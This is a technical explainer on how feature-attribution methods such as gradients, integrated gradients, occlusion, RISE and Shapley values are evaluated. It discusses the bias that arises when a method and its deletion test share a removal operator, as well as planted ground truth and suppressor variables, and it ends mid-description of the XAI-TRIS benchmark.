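# Evaluating feature attributions without reusing their own masking scheme: planted ground truth and scoring with several removal operators

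## Attribution methods, removal operators and deletion tests

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the output. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution formally. A model f takes an input x with d features and returns one number, such as its score for the class "cow". An attribution method takes f and x and returns d numbers that divide the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. For images, researchers usually overlay these numbers on the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map.

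Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a typical use of attribution in *RISE*. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. Their heatmap for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suggested that the training data might have contained few black sheep.

An attribution is plausible if it picks out what a person would have picked out, and faithful if it picks out what the model used. Plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. A heatmap that marks the road is faithful, but it will score lower on a test that compares heatmaps with a hand-drawn box around the car. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) give another example, in which part of the evidence that a handwritten digit is a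 3 and not an 8 is the blank space on its left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

Researchers can't look up which features a deep network used, so they test an attribution's faithfulness by experiment. They remove the features it ranks highest and record how the output changes. But many attribution methods also work by removing features, so a good score may show only that the method and the test remove features in the same way.

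### How the methods arrive at their scores

The oldest method is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Computing all of these derivatives takes only one backward pass through the network. Samek and colleagues object that the gradient measures which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value.

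Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, starts from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but without gradients. It splits the output score among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the split layer by layer down to the pixels. In its strict form, each split preserves the total, so the pixel scores sum to f(x).

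The remaining methods treat the model as a black box. Occlusion covers one region at a time and scores it by the drop in the output. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers many regions at once. Petsiuk and colleagues drew random 7 × 7 grids of on and off cells, enlarged them into soft-edged masks the size of the image, and ran ResNet50 on 8,000 masked copies of each image. A pixel's score is the average output over the copies in which it stayed visible. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. If features are added one at a time, the Shapley value of feature i is the change in the output when i is added, averaged over all possible orders.

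Differences between the methods are easiest to see on a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, for which *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) derives the scores that several of them return. The gradient is the weight w_i. Gradient times input gives w_i x_i, as do integrated gradients from a zero baseline and occlusion that sets the covered feature to zero. (The paper's derivation for integrated gradients gives half that amount, apparently by mistake, but the ranking is the same.) RISE gives half of w_i x_i plus a constant that is the same for every feature, so it also ranks features by w_i x_i. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5. The gradient ranks the first feature higher, 3 against 1, while the other methods rank the second higher, because its product is 5 against 3. Both rankings are valid, since the gradient measures the effect of a small change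 to a feature, and the product measures the effect of the feature's actual value compared with zero.

Occlusion, RISE and Shapley values need a removal operator, the rule that fills in features treated as absent. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, but it shifts all features together rather than masking them one at a time. The gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation need neither. Gradient times input takes no explicit baseline, but the linear case shows that it implicitly compares the input with zero.

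### Filling the gap

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that a trained network is a function of all its inputs, so its output is undefined when some of them are left out. A network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels requires 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network such as ResNet50 slides small filters across the image, and a filter must have numbers to multiply even where pixels have been removed, so other values have to replace them.

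The crudest removal operator replaces pixels with a constant. The original versions of Occlusion and RISE use zeros, while other methods use mid-grey or the dataset's mean colour. No constant is inherently neutral. For example, black is a poor replacement when the class is "piano", because many pianos are black. Random noise avoids favouring any one colour. Blur keeps the picture smooth, but Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove anything, because a large, soft shape such as a mountain remains visible.

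Other operators fill the missing region using real data. One can copy the region from a random training image, or do so with many images and average the outputs. An inpainting model instead generates content that fits the visible surroundings. Recent ones are often diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. The results look natural, but they can restore the very feature that was deleted. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good inpainting model will paint the snow back in when it is deleted, and will add more snow when the dog is deleted.

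Vision transformers can process an image with some regions missing. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed image regions by dropping their tokens without replacing them.

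Once one has chosen a removal operator, one can ask for the model's output on any subset of the features. This is the value function, v(S): the output when the features in the set S keep their real values and the operator fills in all the others. With a fixed baseline r it reads

v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

where S̄ stands for the features outside S. If the fill is random, v(S) is an average over draws, and then it matters where the draws come from. Suppose that a medical model takes height and weight, that the patient is a tall adult, and that weight is the feature to remove. Drawing weights from the whole dataset will sometimes give this adult the weight of a toddler. Drawing only from people of similar height will not, but it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to get for images. Sarpong and Commey call the first value function interventional and the second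 conditional, and note that in general the two agree only when the features are independent.

All three masking methods are summaries of v. Write N for the full set of features. Occlusion reports v(N) − v(N without i). RISE, apart from its soft mask edges, reports the average of v(S) over random sets S that contain i. The Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

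with the sum running over every set S that lacks i. The removal operator enters each of these formulas through v, so a different operator can mean different scores for the same model and the same input.

### The deletion test

The usual test of faithfulness takes an attribution at its word.

1. Rank the features of one input from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top block of pixels, using a removal operator.
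3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the original class.
4. Go on down the ranking, restoring nothing.
5. Plot the output against the share of features removed, take the area under the curve, and average over many inputs.

Suppose a model's output is a constant 1 plus contributions of 5, 3 and 1 from three features, and removing a feature sets its contribution to zero. Removing the features in the correct order, strongest first, gives outputs of 10, 5, 2 and 1, which average 4.5. An attribution that swaps the two strongest features gives 10, 7, 2 and 1, which average 5.0. The better attribution has the lower average because the output falls sooner.

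Samek and colleagues used an early version of the deletion test for colour images. They replaced 9 × 9 pixel blocks with uniform random noise, starting with the most relevant, until they had replaced 100 blocks (15.7% of the image). They repeated this ten times per ranking on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They chose noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the model's output. They measured the average drop from the starting output, which is the area over the curve, so higher values are better. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest on all three datasets, and the gradient did worse than a random ranking on one of them.

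Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the names "deletion" and "insertion". Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output as pixels are set to zero, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the real pixels, most important first. The output should rise quickly, so a higher score is better. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because the classifier may classify an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, and blurring leaves fewer such sharp edges. They did not use blurring for deletion because blurring small regions hardly lowers the output, since a good classifier can infer the lost detail from the surroundings. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method, RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. The next best method they compared was LIME, which switches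 image regions on and off and fits a linear model to the responses. It scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE hides pixels by setting them to zero, as this deletion test does, so the method and the test used the same removal operator.

A deletion test can also start from the bottom of the ranking. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) compares the two orders. Deleting the most relevant features first should make the output fall fast, while deleting the least relevant first should keep it high for as long as possible. In the toy model, least-relevant-first deletion gives 10, 9, 6, 1. Insertion onto an all-zero canvas gives the same values in reverse: 1, 6, 9, 10. This holds for any model, because removing the bottom 70% of the features leaves the same input as inserting the top 30%. It no longer holds if the two procedures use different fills,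 as they do in the original RISE tests.

| Score | Procedure | A good attribution scores | Toy model, correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, area under the curve | Remove the most relevant first | Low | 4.5 |
| Area over the same curve | Remove the most relevant first | High | 5.5 |
| Least-relevant-first, area under the curve | Remove the least relevant first | High | 6.5 |
| Insertion, area under the curve | Restore the most relevant first | High | 6.5 |

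### Inputs unlike the training data

In the toy model, the output falls only because a feature's contribution is lost. In a real network, it can also fall because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. For example, when black squares cover parts of a photograph, the output may reflect the squares more than the absence of what they cover.

Jain and colleagues show this with a picture of a flatworm that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. When they blacked out patches of the picture, the network changed its answer to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they covered the most relevant patches, the least relevant or a random selection. A grid of black squares does look like a crossword. They use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the way features are marked as missing. Across ImageNet, blacking out random patches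 pushed the network's answers towards a few classes such as maze and carton, and with a quarter of the image covered, the answers were largely unrelated to the original class. A small vision transformer with dropped tokens mostly kept its answer or moved to a related one, such as "sea slug", which it once gave for the flatworm.

Missingness bias can make a deletion test uninformative. Jain and colleagues removed the patches ranked highest by four heatmaps: LIME's for the network under test, LIME's for the same architecture trained from another random seed, LIME's for a different architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate. On the transformer with dropped tokens, the network's own heatmap changed it most often and the random one had little effect. LIME itself relies on masking, so its ResNet heatmaps may have been poor to begin with,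 but a test in which random rankings do as well as any other does not measure faithfulness. One response is to retrain the network on masked images.

How much of a score comes from such inputs seems to depend on the test. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from its nearest training example in the network's internal representation. For ResNet-50, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, which is unsurprising because insertion starts with no real picture. Most of the deletion score came early, from images still close to the training data. This is slightly at odds with the flatworm example, where ResNet-50 went wrong after only a small part of the picture was removed. But distance from the training data is only a proxy, and an image that is fairly close by this measure can still mislead the network. Among the standard fills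 they tried, the ones that removed information most thoroughly also pushed the images furthest from the training data.

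## How a shared removal operator biases the score

When occlusion and a deletion test use the same removal operator, the attribution scores directly measure the effects that the test will measure. If the operators differ, the scores measure something else, and the ranking can score poorly on the test even though occlusion worked correctly.

### The best order on a linear model

The bias is easiest to derive for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + c. Replacing feature i with its baseline value b_i lowers the output by

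Δ_i = w_i (x_i − b_i)

whichever other features the test has already replaced. Suppose the test removes the features in the order u₁, u₂, …, u_d and adds up the outputs after each removal, so that a lower sum is better. The first removal lowers all d of these outputs, the next lowers d − 1 of them, and the last lowers only one. The sum is

d·f(x) − [ d·Δ_u₁ + (d − 1)·Δ_u₂ + … + 1·Δ_u_d ]

It is smallest when the largest drops have the largest multipliers, so the best order runs from the largest Δ_i to the smallest. Occlusion with baseline b computes exactly Δ_i. So no method can beat it on a deletion test that uses the same baseline, whatever the weights are. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with that baseline also return Δ_i, so they tie with occlusion.

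A linear model with weights w = (2, 1, 3) and no constant outputs 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 for the input x = (3, 4, 1). With a baseline of zero, the drops are (6, 4, 3), so occlusion ranks the features 1, 2, 3 (order A). With a baseline of (2.5, 0, 0), the drop for feature 1 shrinks to 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 1. The drops are then (1, 4, 3), so occlusion ranks the features 2, 3, 1 (order B). The table shows how both orders score on both tests, along with the order given by the gradient, which depends only on the weights.

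| Removal order | Outputs, zero baseline | Sum | Outputs, baseline (2.5, 0, 0) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 2, 3 (occlusion with zeros) | 7, 3, 0 | 10 | 12, 8, 5 | 25 |
| B: 2, 3, 1 (occlusion with 2.5, 0, 0) | 9, 6, 0 | 15 | 9, 6, 5 | 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 (gradient) | 10, 4, 0 | 14 | 10, 9, 5 | 24 |

Order A beats order B 10 to 15 on the first test and loses to it 25 to 20 on the second. The model and the input are the same in both tests, and neither attribution contains any error. The gradient comes second both times. It also measures its own quantity exactly, but it doesn't share a removal operator with either test because it doesn't use one.

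Both baselines could easily come up in practice. Suppose feature 1 is a blood measurement that is normally about 2.5. The patient's value of 3 is far from zero but close to normal, so the measurement matters most when the baseline is zero and least when it is a typical patient. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) mentions blood sugar as a case where zero would be a bad baseline.

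A mismatch lowers the score only if it changes the order of the features, because the test uses only the ranking. If the baseline for feature 1 rises gradually from zero, order A remains the best until the baseline passes 1. The best order is then 2, 1, 3 until the baseline passes 1.5, and order B after that. Two operators that replace removed features in nearly the same way may therefore give the same result.

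### Models with interactions

Hama and colleagues show that the argument holds for any additive model, not just a linear one. An additive model's output is a sum of separate functions of the individual features. The drop from replacing a feature is therefore still independent of the other features, the best order still runs from the largest drop to the smallest, and the Shapley values equal the drops. The argument also holds for an increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression.

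When features interact, an attribution method can use the same removal operator as the test and still miss the best removal order. Take f(x) = 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ with all three features equal to 1, and suppose the attribution methods and the test all remove a feature by setting it to zero. The output starts at 7. Removing either feature 1 or feature 2 sets the product to zero, so occlusion gives the scores (4, 4, 3). Removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves outputs of 3, 3 and 0, which sum to 6, because removing feature 2 after feature 1 changes nothing. Shapley values split the product's 4 between its two features and give (2, 2, 3). The order 3, 1, 2 leaves 4, 0 and 0, which sum to 4. The best order is 1, 3, 2, which leaves 3, 0 and 0, for a sum of 3.

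Deep networks have many interactions between features, so using the same removal operator for attribution and scoring does not guarantee the best score. It may still raise the score, and only an experiment can show by how much.

### Different operators, different winners

Picard and colleagues argue that even on linear models, the choice of operator determines which method scores best. They prove that when the test replaces removed features with zeros, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, RISE and Occlusion all reach the lowest possible deletion score. This is the derivation above with b = 0.

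Their second proposition concerns an operator that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature. They claim that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then the best methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it equals the gradient on a linear model. The claim is backwards, because the added number is ½ on average and the operator therefore raises the expected output by w_i/2. A test that looks for the lowest outputs should begin with the smallest weight, but the gradient begins with the largest. In the three-feature example, the gradient's order 3, 1, 2 is the worst possible. It gives expected outputs of 14.5, 15.5 and 16, which sum to 46, while the reverse order gives 13.5, 14.5 and 16, which sum to 44.

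The lesson they draw survives the correction. With zeros, the best order depends on the products w_i x_i. With added noise, it depends on the weights alone, so a ranking that is best under one operator will in general not be best under the other. (If the noise averaged zero, the expected output would never change and every order would tie.)

They then tested the point on a trained ResNet50. They computed attributions with over 15 methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet images and ran the deletion test with eleven fills, including zeros, the dataset's mean or median colour, a random colour, the image's own average colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and scrambled versions of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, as it did on a vision transformer.

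The noise fills in this list replace pixels instead of adding to them, so the second proposition would not apply to them even if it were correct. On a linear model, replacing a feature with a random number between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing it with ½. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, ½ is mid-grey, so occlusion with mid-grey patches would score best.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient by removing the most relevant regions first. When the gaps were filled with content from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first and the gradient last. Filling them with a diffusion model instead put relevance propagation first and integrated gradients last, so someone who wanted to promote integrated gradients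 could have reported only the first result.

These experiments show that the removal operator affects the ranking, but they do not isolate the effect of using the same operator in the attribution method and the test. Picard and colleagues left every attribution method on its default settings and varied only the test. Part of the change in the rankings may come from how each fill disturbs the network. When they gave a ResNet50 images made only of fill, it predicted a class with high confidence for most of the fills they tried.

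They propose filling the removed regions with an image optimised for the network under test, so that the activations entering its last layer are zero. This fill removed information more effectively than the standard fills while keeping the images closer to the training data. It may make the test more reliable, but an attribution method could still regain the advantage by masking with the same image.

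Their insertion rankings for ResNet50 changed much less from fill to fill. Their explanation is that insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, so it favours whichever ranking most quickly restores something the network can recognise, and that depends little on the fill. Stable rankings are therefore not enough to show that a test measures faithfulness.

### How large the advantage is

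To measure the effect of matching, one has to vary the operator in the method and in the test independently. Blücher and colleagues did this with Shapley values. They divided images into 25 regions, computed Shapley values for a ResNet50 with each of four operators, and scored the results on tests with the same four:

- the dataset's mean colour;
- content from a random training image;
- a single colour drawn from the image itself, which they call "histogram";
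- cv2 inpainting, which fills the gap from the surrounding pixels without a generative model.

Their main score is symmetric relevance gain, the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. A random ranking scores 0, and higher scores are better. The table shows, in thousandths, how far each set of Shapley values scored below the matched set.

| Operator in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training image | Test: histogram | Test: cv2 |
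|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | matched | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training image | 1.0 | matched | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Histogram | 10.6 | 60.9 | matched | 62.1 |
| cv2 | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | matched |

The matched set won 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was practically a tie, with Shapley values computed with training images ahead by 0.0015. The average shortfall was about 0.04. The authors also scored the same attributions by most-relevant-first removal alone. Matching again won 11 of 12, and the exception was a near-tie with a difference of 0.0007. The differences were smaller under this score, about 0.008 on average and 0.015 at most.

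This advantage varies so much between pairs of operators that no single correction could remove it from a published score. It also changes when the two operators swap roles. Shapley values computed with training images lost almost nothing on the mean-colour test, while those computed with the mean colour lost 0.065 on the training-image test.

Some of the variation may come from how similar the operators are. Covert and colleagues compared 30 explanation methods on a model that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns over $50,000. Replacing removed features with fixed default values, or with values drawn uniformly at random, gave attributions quite unlike the rest. The operators that drew replacement values from the data gave similar attributions, and two of them gave nearly identical ones. A test that used one of those two operators could hardly favour attributions made with it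 over those made with the other.

The choice of removal operator may hardly matter in some settings. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) compares two versions of an attribution method for networks that locate objects in images, one that fills masked regions with zeros and one that blurs them. Their deletion and insertion scores were nearly identical. At most one version can have matched the fill used in each test, so the mismatch barely affected the other's score. However, this comparison covers only one method and one pair of fills.

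Whether an advantage of 0.04 or 0.07 matters depends on how far apart the competing methods are. Blücher and colleagues compared several on the cv2 test:

| Method | Operator in the method | Symmetric relevance gain, cv2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | cv2 (matched) | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | mean colour (worst mismatch) | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | none | 0.35 |
| PredDiff | cv2 (matched) | 0.33 |
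| ArchAttribute | cv2 (matched) | 0.25 |
| Gradient | none | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | zero baseline | 0.23 |

Shapley values beat relevance propagation even with the worst of the four operators, and the paper takes this as evidence that the choice of operator does not dominate the test. That is a fair conclusion about the order of the methods, but the size of the lead does depend on the operator. A paper that reported only the matched result would show a lead of 0.12 over relevance propagation. That lead shrinks by between 0.05 and 0.07 with one of the other operators, so matching accounts for roughly half of it.

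Matching the test's operator also does not compensate for a weaker method. PredDiff removes one region at a time from the full image, and ArchAttribute adds one region to an image from which everything else is missing. Both used the same operator as the test, and both scored below relevance propagation, which uses no removal operator. The scores of the three matched methods range from 0.25 to 0.47, a spread about three times the largest effect of matching. How a method combines the results of its removals matters more here than which fill it uses, as expected from the small model with a product term.

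Shapley values have a less secure lead when the test uses a removal operator that matches none of the methods. Blücher and colleagues ran such a test by filling the removed regions with a diffusion model, which was too slow to use for computing Shapley values. They removed the most relevant regions first and scored each method by its improvement over a random ranking. Shapley values computed with training images scored 0.22, relevance propagation 0.21, and Shapley values computed with the mean colour 0.20. Scores on this measure are generally closer together, so the loss of matching does not fully explain the narrower gap. But in this test, using the mean colour instead of training images was enough to put Shapley values behind relevance propagation.

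All of these figures come from the January 2024 preprint of the paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2024. They cover one network and one number of regions, so they show roughly how large the advantage is but may not hold for other networks or numbers of regions.

RISE's lead over LIME on the original zero-filled deletion test was 0.014, about as large as the biggest advantage that Blücher and colleagues found for matching with the same removal order. The comparison is rough, since one test removed pixels and the other removed large regions. It also doesn't show that RISE owed its success to matching, because RISE also won the insertion test, which uses a blurred canvas that RISE does not.

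### The case for matching

One can reasonably defend using the same operator for the attribution and the test, because no operator is correct for every purpose and the choice can be treated as part of the definition of importance. For a given network and image, how much a region matters compared with a mid-grey patch has a definite answer. An attribution computed with mid-grey patches estimates that answer, and a test with mid-grey patches checks the estimate. A test with blurred patches instead checks how much the region matters compared with a blurred version of it. In the three-feature example, order B scores badly on the zero-baseline test although it is exactly right for the baseline it was meant for.

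Covert and colleagues support the premise, concluding that no single value function is right for explaining models, because each describes a different aspect of the model and suits different users. Hama and colleagues call the choice of baseline a policy that should depend on the study's aims and the model's strengths and weaknesses. In their example, changing only a few pixels of an image makes a classifier give it a different label. A deletion test that moves the original image towards the altered one will show that a few pixels decide the classification, while an insertion test that starts from a blurred background may show that many are needed. They consider both results correct.

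In some applications, the question determines the baseline. Hama and colleagues work with regression models, where both the input and the baseline can be real observations. Someone who wants to know why a model values one house above another should replace the features of the first house with those of the second, in both the attribution and the test. Using a different baseline in the test, to avoid matching the attribution, would make the test irrelevant to that question.

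Most masking methods only estimate their scores, so the accuracy of those estimates is also worth checking. With 25 regions there are over 33 million subsets to keep, and a method that computes Shapley values can run the network on only a small sample of them. Blücher and colleagues kept the number of regions at 25 so that their estimates would stabilize. A matched test can help show whether a larger sample improves a ranking, or whether a method that needs less computation does nearly as well. Hama and colleagues compared integrated gradients with kernel SHAP, which computes or approximates Shapley values. Kernel SHAP did best overall on their two datasets, but integrated gradients came close with much less computation.

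The score is an imperfect measure even for this purpose. In the model with a product term, exact Shapley values still did not rank the features in the best order, so an imperfect score on a matched test doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates are poor. The matching is also often only partial. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values from the logarithm of the class probability but scored them on the probability itself. When there are few enough features to compute Shapley values in full, comparing the estimates with those values is a cleaner check.

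The defence covers comparisons between methods designed to answer the same question. It does not cover a claim that a masking method is more faithful than the gradient or layer-wise relevance propagation because it scored higher on a test that uses the masking method's own operator. The gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation were not designed to predict the effect of that operator. Researchers who introduce a new masking method often want to make this kind of claim.

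A matched test also cannot show that the operator was a sensible choice, because the method and the test share the operator's flaws. Suppose a black pixel is important to a classifier and the operator replaces removed pixels with black. Removing this pixel changes nothing, so the method gives it a score of zero. The test makes the same replacement, so the output again stays the same and the score of zero counts as correct. On a linear model, this happens when x_i = b_i, which makes Δ_i zero however large the weight is.

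The same is true of missingness bias. In the flatworm example, an attribution method that uses black patches may correctly identify which patches change the network's answer. A deletion test that also uses black patches will confirm its ranking. Both results are correct for pictures with black squares on them, but they do not show what the network relied on in the original photograph. Finding that out requires information about the network that does not come from the removal operator.

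## Relevance in the data and reliance in the model

Planting a feature gives an experimenter evidence about a model without masking anything. The experimenter adds something to the data, such as a watermark on photographs of dogs, ties it to the label, trains a model, and checks whether the attributions highlight it. This scores the attributions against a list of planted features, so no method can gain an advantage by sharing a masking scheme with the test.

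A key of this kind is true of the data if its features are statistically related to the label, whatever any model does with them (data relevance). It is true of the model if the model's output depends on those features (model reliance). Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, similarly distinguish a ground truth about how the data arose from one about how the model behaves. Planting a feature establishes only its relevance, because reliance depends on what the network learned. A network can ignore a relevant feature or rely on an irrelevant one.

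### Relevant features that the model ignores

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features both equal it, so x₁ = x₂ = y. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 are all perfectly accurate. A data key lists both features for all three models. A model key lists only x₁ for the first, only x₂ for the second and both for the third. An attribution that gives all the credit to x₁ is right for the first model and entirely wrong for the second, but it gets the same score against the data key in both cases.

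Accuracy on the data cannot show which of these models training has produced, because the models disagree only when x₁ and x₂ differ, and in the data they never do. When two features are perfectly redundant, which one the model relies on affects only its outputs on out-of-distribution inputs. This still matters in practice, since the two features may differ once the model is in use.

The choice of removal operator determines whether Shapley values differ between the models. When y = 1 and zeros replace missing features, the first model gets the scores (1, 0) and the second gets (0, 1). If missing features are instead drawn from the conditional distribution, either feature determines the other. The value function is then 0 with no features and 1 with one or both, for all three models, so each model gets (½, ½).

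### Irrelevant features that the model needs

A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the label by itself but improves predictions in combination with others. Let the label z and the interference d be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. One sensor records x₁ = z + d, and a second records only the interference, x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, although x₂ is uncorrelated with z. Without the second sensor, the best prediction is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of ½.

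At z = 2 and d = 1, the features are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the output is 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output to −1, an effect of 3. Setting x₂ to zero raises it to 3, an effect of −1. Conditional Shapley values need the average output for each set of known features:

- With neither feature known, v = 0, the mean of z.
- With only x₁ = 3 known, v = 1.5, because z and d have equal variance and each accounts on average for half of x₁.
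- With only x₂ = 1 known, v = 0, because d carries no information about z.
- With both known, v = 2.

Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives

φ₁ = ½ (1.5 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 1.75

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 1.5) = 0.25

Conditional filling shrinks the suppressor's score and reverses its sign, but does not remove it.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked through a more general version of this example, in which the two features have correlated noise. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and both kinds of Shapley value give the suppressor a nonzero score. The few methods that give it zero use the statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the sensor example.

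Redundant features are a problem for Pattern, however. If f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the output covaries equally with both features, so Pattern gives x₂ full credit even though the model doesn't use it.

| | Suppressor: f = x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1) | Redundancy: f = x₁ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Model key | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ |
| Zero-baseline effects | 3, −1 | 1, 0 |
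| Conditional Shapley values | 1.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The model key and the data key differ in both columns, so no method could match both keys in either column. The zero-baseline effects match the model key in both columns, and Pattern matches the data key in both. Conditional Shapley values credit both features in each column, so they match the model key in one column and the data key in the other.

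### Is credit to a suppressor a mistake?

Researchers around Stefan Haufe in Berlin treat such credit as a false positive. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) propose that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They base their argument on how people use attributions. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, the attribution looks the same whether the model is discriminating or is using that input to cancel an effect of sex on some other feature, making its output less dependent on sex.

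Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, despite being told to fast. In their simplified formula, the expected reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 130 is close to the 125 expected of a healthy patient after an intake of 100, but also to the 133 expected of a diabetic patient after an intake of 20. For the same reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when breakfast was large, and Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score. A reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

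Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to deletion tests, which also give higher scores to attributions that credit suppressors. In the sensor example, replacing x₂ with zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and replacing x₁ raises it to 2. A test that measures lost accuracy therefore counts x₂ as important.

The opposing view is that a faithful attribution must report what the model uses, and this model uses x₂. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly hold this view, even for models that rely on spurious correlations. Researchers disagree in the same way about Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones evaluate the model at points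 that never occur in real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "important". Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but argue that this is not enough to support the conclusions people draw. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all, since in cases like the sensor example the output is statistically independent of x₂. But that independence holds only because x₁ changes along with x₂. When the interference grows, both sensors register it and the output does not change, but it does change if someone overwrites x₂ alone or the second sensor breaks. So crediting x₂ is correct if the question is about the model's function, and it is a mistake to read that credit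 as a claim about the label.

The statistical association property also has a difficulty. Suppose the label records whether two fair coins match. Each coin alone is independent of the label, so a rule that checks one feature at a time would credit neither. Martin and Haufe concede that such a rule is insufficient. (Their printed example, the product of two 0/1 variables, lacks the property they claim for it, but the coin example has it.) Checking features jointly doesn't solve the problem, because it would also credit suppressors, which the single-feature rule excludes. As *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out, a suppressor is independent of the label but becomes dependent on it once the other feature is known, just as each coin does.

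Martin and Haufe separate the two cases by using causal knowledge. Their variant of the Shapley value measures what a feature adds when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, breakfast no longer carries information about diabetes, so its score is zero. The method requires knowing what causes what, which often can't be learned from the data alone. For example, if the two coins determine the label, the method credits both. If the label and the first coin determine the second coin, the data look exactly the same, but the first coin is now a suppressor and gets no credit. An experimenter who generates the data knows which case holds. The method is also unsuited to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. And because it analyses the label itself, it cannot describe what a particular network relies on.

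### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark on the data side of this dispute. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions but multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it.
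- In the rigid task, the shapes move and rotate.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either added to or subtracted from the background, and the class depends on whether their signs match.

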